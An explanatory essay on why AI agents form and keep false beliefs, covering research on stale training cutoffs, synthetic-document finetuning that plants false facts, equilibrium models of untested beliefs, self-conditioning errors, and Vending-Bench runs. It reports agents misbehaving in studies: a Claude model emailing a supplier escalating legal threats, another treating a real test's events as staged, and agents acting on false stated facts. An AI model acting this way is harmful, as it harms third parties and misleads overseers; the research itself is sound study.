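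*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects examples from outside simulators of agents that did their tasks well according to their own models but still caused trouble. In Boston, driverless cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Their objective of avoiding obstacles was good, but their models didn't include the fact that edging forward would scare the birds away. The developers later added this knowledge. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and got caught in it. The problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia, presumably because its designers had not expected people to sleep on the floor.

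Some of their other examples are harder to classify. A driverless car may speed through a puddle and soak a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model. But even if the car knew it would soak the pedestrian, it would still drive through if it had no reason not to, so the problem is closer to an incomplete objective than to a false belief.

### Knowledge that has gone out of date

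A language model's training data ends on some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the current one. In one test, they asked the model directly. In the other, they gave it a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it predicted a past-tense verb next, as in "there was", or a present or future one. They counted the first year for which it predicted the present or future as the model's current year.

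On the verb test, 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions placed the present an average of 0.85 years from the end of their training data. Models trained to follow instructions gave a similar answer on both tests. A model's weights contain no information about how long ago the data ended, so without other information the model behaves as though it ended recently.

An operator can state the date in the prompt, but this may correct only part of the belief. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a new year in this way, the year the models stated moved to the target 94.6 per cent of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses did so only 1.7 per cent of the time. Further training on documents with shifted dates moved the year implied by tense to the target in only one of eight models. These were fairly small open models, and choosing "was" over "is" does no harm. Still,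 the result shows that a model can state the right date while some of its other assumptions about time remain out of date.

An agent can also keep an outdated belief when someone corrects it directly. Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025. The day before, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade the model that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly rejected his evidence and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

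Gemini evidently gave 2025 some prior probability, or the search would have made no difference. Its mistake looks more like treating clues as weak evidence, as in the offline example. A user playing a trick would also supply convincing evidence, so evidence from the user does little to show whether it is really 2025. Search results are better evidence because a user can't easily fake them. This is only one conversation, known mainly from Karpathy's own posts, but the same mistake could do harm if, say, an agent rejected a genuine invoice as a forgery because of its date.

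### Real work mistaken for a test

The same model has also treated real work as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using it to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model concluded that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", then edited it for flow and clarity.

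A model may mistake real events for invented ones because its prior knowledge is out of date. A model that assumes the year is 2024 would conclude that a detailed account of events in 2025 is made up. Developers also put models through many artificial exercises, which could lead a model to expect the next task to be artificial too. In a discussion of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one user reported often seeing similar reasoning, and another wondered whether it was a side effect of training Gemini to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants text to hijack a model. Neither user offered a test of these explanations.

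The editing case is weak evidence that the model's belief guided its actions, because the model did the job it was given and would probably have done much the same if it had thought the events were real. The belief would matter more in an agent with access to a company's servers, because an agent that treated its work there as fiction would also treat the company's real customers as fictional.

### Planting false facts through training

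In all the cases so far, we can't be sure which prior caused the mistake. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a particular false belief in a model and observing what the model does with it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They described a world in which a false claim was true, for example that cakes should bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). A language model then generated ideas for kinds of documents that might mention the claim, wrote many examples and revised them to make them more realistic. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents as though they were ordinary training text.

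Researchers tested whether a model believed false claims by using two kinds of multiple-choice question, open-ended questions, and a comparison in which the model saw the true and false accounts together and chose the more likely one. The model accepted a wide range of false claims, but not the most absurd ones. It was least likely to favour the false account in the comparison, especially when the claim was less plausible. After training on documents which said that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve a physics problem, but it recognised that the law was wrong when shown it alongside the inverse square law. So a model can act on a false belief even when it knows enough to reject it, if nothing prompts it to compare the belief with the truth.

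Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method more thoroughly by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and a few were egregious, like the gravity law. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages partly to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

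Except in the egregious cases, the trained models consistently used the planted false facts in practical tasks. These tasks depended on a fact without asking about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

The beliefs also mostly persisted when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, which reduced its belief only slightly. When they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact for four turns, the trained model often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference in another model, Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model noted that 350 °F was common advice for cakes and still chose 450 °F. Belief in the egregious facts was much easier to weaken.

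Probes gave more mixed results. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. When they succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text does.

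*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* replicates some of Wang, Griffin and colleagues' results. It argues that measurement is the main weakness of this research, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that can be checked. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the practical tasks, which measure what the model does.

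The experiments used tens of thousands of documents that all repeated one false claim, and most accidental errors in training data would be repeated far less often. The planted claims were also about the world in general rather than the agent's own situation. But the most plausible claims, especially those that nothing in the original training data contradicted, were the hardest to tell from real knowledge. Many facts about a particular workplace, such as which of two servers holds the live data, are open to this kind of error because an agent has no general knowledge that would make a false claim about them look absurd.

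### False statements in instructions

An operator can give an agent a false belief far more easily by writing it in the prompt than by training the model on it. Slocum and colleagues compared prompting with their training method, using the most convincing of 20 prompts for each false fact. The prompted model used the false facts in practical tasks about as readily as the trained one, but often abandoned them when challenged.

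Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe false facts given in its prompt. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in a labelled part of the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in the same place and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the resulting beliefs were still weaker under challenge than those produced by training on a single fact.

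They also checked the model's activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" as it answered. These signs were strong when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model the activations for a false fact were similar to those for a true one. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on what appears in the model's answers.

When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and the measure counts any such answer as a failure, so the model's 9 per cent result doesn't show that it resisted false instructions. Sutradhar and Roger also found that small models often acted as though ordinary false statements in their prompts were true, without any special training. An agent that writes "according to my instructions, this system is offline" and then attacks the system does the same damage as one that doesn't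 mention the source. Anthropic's Claude models received a false statement of this kind in security tests where they could in fact reach the real internet. Citing the source does at least give someone who reads the agent's reasoning a specific claim to check.

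## Why does experience often fail to correct a false belief?

An agent's choices affect what it observes, so a false belief can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it. Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. Option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives a reward of 2. But the agent is 95 per cent sure that it would lose 100 the first time it tried B, after which it would go back to A. It assigns the other 5 per cent to the true reward of 2. Its discount factor is 0.95, so it values a reward in the next round at 0.95 times the same reward now.

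Staying with A for ever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. If B costs 100, trying it is worth −100 + 0.95 × 20 = −81. If B pays 2, the agent will keep choosing it, which is worth 40. The expected value of trying B is therefore:

0.95 × (−81) + 0.05 × 40 = −74.95

So the agent stays with A. It expects to get 1 each round and does, but A gives 1 whether or not B is dangerous. After a thousand rounds of correct predictions, the agent is still 95 per cent sure that B is dangerous, although trying B once would show that it isn't.

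The agent would try B if it thought the chance of the loss was below about 17 per cent. If it thought the chance was 95 per cent, it would try B only if it cared enough about the distant future to have a discount factor above about 0.9995.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about how the others will play, and those beliefs are exactly right, even about situations that never come up. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) keeps the first condition but only requires beliefs to be right about what happens when everyone plays as they actually do. Players can be wrong about what would happen if they did something else, and they never see anything that contradicts them. The agent that stays with A is in a self-confirming equilibrium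 if B's payoff is treated as a move by nature.

False beliefs that rule out an action tend to last longer than those that recommend one, because people don't see the results of actions they never try. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a ruler who wrongly expects a permanently high tax on corn to raise more revenue. The ruler imposes the tax, the peasants eat their seed instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero, which exposes the mistake. If the ruler instead wrongly expects a good policy to fail, nobody tries the policy and there is no new evidence to correct the belief. Beliefs that last longer aren't always more harmful, since a single bad action can do a lot of damage before anyone learns from it.

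Even when evidence about the untried option appears, it can be misleading. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. An economist studying these episodes would conclude that refusing drives investment away. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and each country's total welfare, including the investor's profit, would be 4 instead of 3. The economist's data are accurate but cover only cases where one country refuses alone.

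Fudenberg and Levine doubt that self-confirming false beliefs explain why companies keep their prices fixed, as an earlier economist had suggested, because companies constantly make small price changes and quickly see the effect on profits. Such beliefs are more likely where people have more to lose by trying something else or must wait a long time to see the results.

In laboratory experiments with the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which offers would be accepted as responders lost by knowingly turning money down. This suggests that such ignorance is expensive, but the subjects typically played only about ten times, so the results don't show that the mistakes would last.

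### Models that stay wrong however much the agent tries

The agent in the two-option example could learn the truth because it gave the truth some probability. An agent with a misspecified model may stay wrong even if it tries every option many times. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's result on misspecified models to agents whose actions affect the data they learn from.

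A Berk-Nash equilibrium has two conditions. Each agent's strategy must be the best one given its beliefs, and it must believe only the hypotheses in its model that fit its observations best. For a single agent with no private information, the measure of fit is:

K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) · D(p(· | a) ‖ q_θ(· | a))

Here σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(· | a) is the true distribution of results after that action, and q_θ(· | a) is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from before. The best hypothesis has the smallest K. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it and still fit perfectly.

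In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent has correct beliefs about the results of the actions it takes. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, it can be wrong even about those results, because the best hypothesis in its model may still predict them inaccurately. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the model includes the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming one.

In their example, an instructor watches a student perform twice. The two results are independent draws from the same bell curve, so her praise or criticism after the first has no effect on the second. But she assumes that the second result will equal the first, plus the effect of her feedback and some random noise. She leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. She mostly criticises students after bad results and praises them after good ones, so on average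 they improve after criticism and get worse after praise. She concludes that criticism helps students and praise harms them.

She then criticises more students than she should, including some who did well. Esponda and Pouzo assume that dishonest feedback harms her reputation in proportion to the size of the lie. If that harm is twice the size of the lie, their formulas imply that she criticises about 81 per cent of performances instead of the correct 50 per cent. She has plenty of experience of both praise and criticism and sees every result, so more experimenting would not help.

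Her predictions are right on average for each kind of feedback, which makes the error easy to miss, but they are wrong for individual students. She expects a student with a terrible first result to do almost as badly the second time, when such students actually do no worse than anyone else on average. Comparing her predictions with the results one student at a time would reveal the mistake.

A misspecified model can also lead an agent to repeat a mistake it has already made. One of their examples is a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10. It would sell an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns far more. But its model can't represent demand that falls so steeply. When it charges only the low price, its best-fitting hypothesis predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, which would make the high price more profitable. When it charges only the high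 price, it learns that sales there are poor, and the low price looks better again. In the only equilibrium, it charges the less profitable high price about once every 36 periods.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle down. A wrong model can still lead to the right action. In their tax example, a worker wrongly thinks that each extra pound is taxed at the same rate at every income, but she still works the right amount because she is right about the rate near her own income.

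### The dogmatic prior

Even an agent that rules nothing out and reasons perfectly can fall into such traps. AIXI is a theoretical agent of this kind, which no real computer could run. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can get stuck if it starts with a bad prior.

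Their proof takes any policy π that a computer could carry out, however poor, and builds a prior that makes AIXI follow it:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ξ is an ordinary prior over all the environments, and ε is a small positive number. If the agent ever departs from π, the environment ν gives it a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". While the agent follows π, ν makes the same predictions as ξ, so no observation changes their relative weights, and the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

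Suppose ε is 0.05 and rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The agent is then about 95 per cent sure that any departure from π leads to hell, so it values a departure at no more than 0.048. It will keep following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.05, even if another policy would give it 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, an agent predicting a sequence of ones and zeros keeps to a policy that gets only a third of them right, though random guessing would get half right.

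The result proves that an agent can consider every possibility and still never find out which is true. It also applies to Bayesian agents much simpler than AIXI, if their priors can be chosen freely. But it proves only that priors that prevent learning exist, not that they are common or that training produces them, and Leike and Hutter say that the priors in their proofs should count as unnatural. There are also exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by the threat of hell, and in some environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally.

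AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows, but it has a false belief about what would happen if it did something else, as in the two-option example.

### Harm that the agent does not observe

A false belief that an action is harmless should be one of the easier kinds to correct, because the agent can learn from taking the action, but only if it observes the harm. In Esponda and Pouzo's framework, each player learns from its own observed consequences, which may never include the consequences for someone else.

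Suppose an agent empties a factory's waste tank every night through a pipe that it believes leads to a treatment plant, but the pipe actually leads to a river. The agent sees only the level of the tank, which falls the same way wherever the pipe leads, so it learns nothing about where the waste goes. It might pollute the river for years even if it wants to protect it.

Experience can even make an agent more confident in a false belief. Suppose a pipe drains into a river, but the agent starts by giving this only a 20 per cent chance. It assumes that pollution would set off an alarm with a 50 per cent chance each night, but nobody has installed an alarm. Each quiet night halves the agent's odds that the pipe drains into the river, and after ten nights it puts the chance at about 0.02 per cent. If it keeps notes for later sessions, it may also record that the pipe is safe.

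Someone other than the agent may notice the harm. A Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone continues its journey uninterrupted, but regulators and the company learned of the problem from a media report and traffic citations. An agent's false belief can therefore last until the people it harms find out who is responsible and reach someone who can change the agent's behaviour.

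### The danger of exploring

Making an agent try more things can remedy too little experience, but it can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough that its average performance eventually approaches the best possible. To do so, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also point out that an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because the best policy inside the trap is easy to learn, however low its rewards.

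The two-option example makes exploring look better than it is, because B is safe by stipulation and the agent cannot know that. If 100 agents each held the same belief about a different option, and their beliefs were well calibrated, 95 of them would lose 100 by trying it. On average, the agents would be about 95 worse off than if they had stayed with A. The same caution that prevents a mistaken agent from discovering its error also protects the many agents that are right.

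Exploring is worse still when the harm falls on people the agent doesn't observe, because the agent causes the harm and learns nothing from it. The factory agent has already run its experiment every night, so repeating it won't help. It needs to look at something different, such as a plan of the pipes. Reading a plan takes little effort and harms no one, so an agent that is good at looking around could avoid much of the conflict between learning and safety. But this only helps if the agent attends to what it finds.

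### Agents that overlook what they find

Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium both assume that agents learn from everything they observe. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do. The researchers planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, using three standard sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday jobs in simulated apps), it was an extra command that, according to its help page, "returns the complete solution to this task".

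The researchers gave each agent ten attempts at each task. They counted a solution as found if it appeared in the output the agent saw, and as used if the agent then ran a command that referred to it, even just to read it. The ranges below cover the three models in their main comparison, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further:

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
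|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The gap was widest in AppWorld. There, gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5 per cent of runs and called the command in 0.5 per cent, although it completed only about 40 per cent of the original tasks without help.

An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone, for example if it suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to review the reasoning of two of the agents in the runs where they found a solution and didn't use it. It found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5 per cent in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In most of them, the agent never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing and moved on. This is good evidence that the agents overlooked it, but it depends on what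 they wrote, and a model that has learned not to cheat might avoid an answer key without explaining why.

Several changes made agents more likely to use what they found:

- With more reasoning before each action, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11 per cent.
- An instruction to explore and investigate every file raised the rate from 23 to 37 per cent.
- A message asking the agent to reflect, sent just as the solution appeared, raised it further to 53 per cent.
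- Taking away a special file-editing tool, so that the agent had to work through the command line, roughly doubled the rate in some SWE-Bench tests.

The researchers argue that the settings that make agents more curious also make them better at the original tasks. The instructions did both, but the editing tool made agents less likely to use the solution and more likely to complete the task. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solutions less often than one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. Three attempts to train agents to notice unexpected information failed.

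The experiment measures how often agents neglect useful information, and doesn't directly measure false beliefs. An agent that ignores a solution file may be right about everything else in its environment. An agent that overlooks a file labelled as the answer would plausibly also overlook a log entry showing that it is connected to the wrong server, but Engländer and colleagues didn't test this. The models they tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may be more attentive.

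## How does one false belief affect later decisions?

An agent's decisions build on one another, so one false belief can lead to a series of harmful decisions that would all be reasonable if the belief were true. Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse and believes that valve A waters the tomatoes, when it actually waters the cucumbers. The tomatoes wilt, so the agent opens valve A for longer. This floods the cucumbers, and their leaves turn yellow. The agent doesn't think it has given the cucumbers any extra water, so it takes the yellow leaves for a disease and sprays them with fungicide. The tomatoes are still wilting, and the agent writes in its notes that this variety needs far more water than usual.

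The agent chose a plan because of its false belief, and carrying it out changed the greenhouse. It then used the same belief to interpret the changes and stored its conclusion for later. It could have stopped this process at any stage by checking whether the soil under the tomatoes was wet.

The stored conclusion makes the mistake harder to undo. Even if someone tells the agent what valve A really does, the cucumbers are still flooded and the note about the tomatoes is still in the file. Because the note doesn't mention valve A, the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it and may now overwater the tomatoes through the correct valve.

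### Errors over 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of an error at each one, whatever happened before. The expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1. For a second agent, the first error raises the chance of an error to 10 per cent at every later step. The chance that it reaches step k without an error is 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, so its expected number of errors, adding up the steps from k = 1 to 100, is:

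Σₖ [0.01 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.10 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ⁻¹)] ≈ 4.3

Both agents have the same 37 per cent chance of making no errors, because they differ only after the first one. But in runs with at least one error, the first agent makes an average of 1.6 errors and the second makes 6.8. A test that counted only perfect runs would rate them equally. The second agent makes nine more errors on average if its first is at step 10, but only one more if its first is at step 90.

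The 10 per cent figure is invented, and real rates have to be measured for each model and task. The rate could even fall after an error if the agent notices it and becomes more careful.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent can become more confident in a false belief just by acting on it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how this can happen in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

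In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. The model correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. It then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has picked the prize, although the real chance is 50 per cent.

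The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because it depends on where the prize is. The model's own choice doesn't, so the model should learn nothing from it. Ortega and colleagues propose that a model treat its own actions as interventions, written do(a), which means that it doesn't use them to infer what caused them. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is the result, the mistaken update and the correct one are:

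Mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The mistaken version includes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The correct version leaves it out, so the model learns from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them. The standard belief update rule for partially observable environments also omits this term, so an agent that follows that rule avoids the mistake.

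In the box example, the model finds out the truth as soon as it opens the box. But false evidence from its own actions can outweigh real evidence. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the model initially gives each machine a 20 per cent probability of being the best, then plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the model should lower its probability for machine 3 to 7.7 per cent. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. Together, the two updates double the odds and raise the probability to 33 per cent. After five losses in a row on machine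 3, the model gives it an 89 per cent probability of being the best, when the correct figure is about 0.1 per cent.

Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations of this game with each method. With the mistaken update, the model settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs. In one, it played the same bad machine 19 times, although it won only five times. With the correct update, it found the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the mistake occurs, but the formulas explain why it happens.

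A model can learn the correct update through a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what an expert would do and acts on its prediction. The expert, who knows the fact hidden from the model, then reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and the model's score depends on how much probability it gave to that action. The expert must be available throughout training. Recordings aren't enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model made a different choice. Ortega and colleagues left the problem of learning from recordings alone unsolved.

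They think language models can make the same mistake. In their invented example, a customer asks a fast-food AI what is on the menu, and it guesses cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu is tacos and the AI agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The problem is small when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the menu is in the prompt. Their analysis concerns models that learn by imitation. Developers now also train many agents on the results of the agents' own actions, which probably makes the mistake less common.

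### Models that see their own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

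Of the seven models in the first test, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If a model has a constant accuracy p at each step, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 per cent chance of no errors is:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99 per cent accuracy, this gives about 69 steps. The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, either because the conversation had become long or because it contained their mistakes.

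To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later answer count as an error.

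The models made more new errors when the conversation history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models did better in long conversations, and three very large ones were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. If so, a model may repeat the pattern without believing the wrong totals are right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that errors lead to more errors, but weaker evidence about false beliefs.

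Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because the system deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they started afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Many current agents also reason before they act, so they may be less prone to this effect. However, an agent partway through a long project often has to rely on its earlier results because it can't redo everything.

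Asking models to check the previous total before continuing helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and their accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but it suits this task because the model needs only the latest total. In the greenhouse, it might hide the agent's record of having opened valve A.

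Sinha and colleagues also looked through records of failed runs on three more realistic sets of tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These figures are rough because the judgements were subjective and covered several kinds of failure, including agents that kept repeating an action that hadn't worked.

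### Vending machines and late deliveries

The best-documented case of an agent's false belief leading to a series of bad decisions comes from a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a sub-agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Each model ran five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run.

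Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218. A person who tried the task once for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and most other models also had at least one run without a sale.

Backlund and Petersson found that the failures usually began when an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had. After placing an order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, it told the sub-agent to put the goods in the machine. If the delivery came later in the day, the goods were not yet in stock and the sub-agent reported an error. The error was accurate evidence that the delivery had not arrived, but the agents took it as a sign that something else was wrong.

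In Sonnet's shortest run, this mistake led to several others. The agent could not stock the machine, a problem that waiting until the afternoon would have solved. It wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, so it looked for a support team that did not exist, then decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it, so the daily fee continued. The agent now believed the business was closed, so it took the fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI. When the system prompted it to continue, the agent replied that there was no business left to run.

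The false belief also harmed other characters in the simulation. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. It eventually demanded more than 30,000 dollars, although the goods had arrived.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover after deciding that its business had failed and stopping work. Much later, it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox all along. To understand the email, it had to compare two dates, which showed that the supplier had sent it after the agent's failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent tried again and made some sales.

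A lack of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled up, and across the models, when the context filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with when sales stopped. But Backlund and Petersson describe how false beliefs led to failure from reading individual runs, and they don't report how many failures began with a false belief about a delivery.

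Their company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end. The results below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both as of late September 2026:

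| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000. The agents' balances show that they can now run the simulated business for a year at a profit, but not how often they still act on false beliefs. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails in such tests. An agent might earn less because it misread a delivery or because it bargained badly.

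Reports of individual runs suggest that newer models can still misjudge their situation by being too trusting or too suspicious. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs saying that GPT-5.1 trusted its environment and suppliers too much. In one case, it paid a supplier that had gone out of business.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model realised that it was in a test and remembered details of the paper describing the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it came twelfth. The model was right that it was in a test, and the test's rules do include bankrupt suppliers, but its score still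 depended on running the business well. It is unclear how much of the low score was due to the model's suspicion rather than weak bargaining.

### False beliefs in memory files

Many agents keep notes in files that they read at the start of each session, so a false belief can last long after the session in which the agent formed it. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone deletes such a belief.

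Researchers put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there with no assigned task. Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but let the agent keep its files. Afterwards, they gave the agents four goals, such as building the tallest possible tower, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with 13 identical ones that had never been on the island and had no notes.

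The notes were useful overall. For example, agents with notes moved an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without them. But the two groups scored similarly on building the tallest tower, and two agents with notes built towers only four blocks high, lower than any built by an agent without notes.

Agent 7, one of the weak tower builders, had wrongly written that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this belief from its files, then ran the edited and original versions five times each on every goal. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

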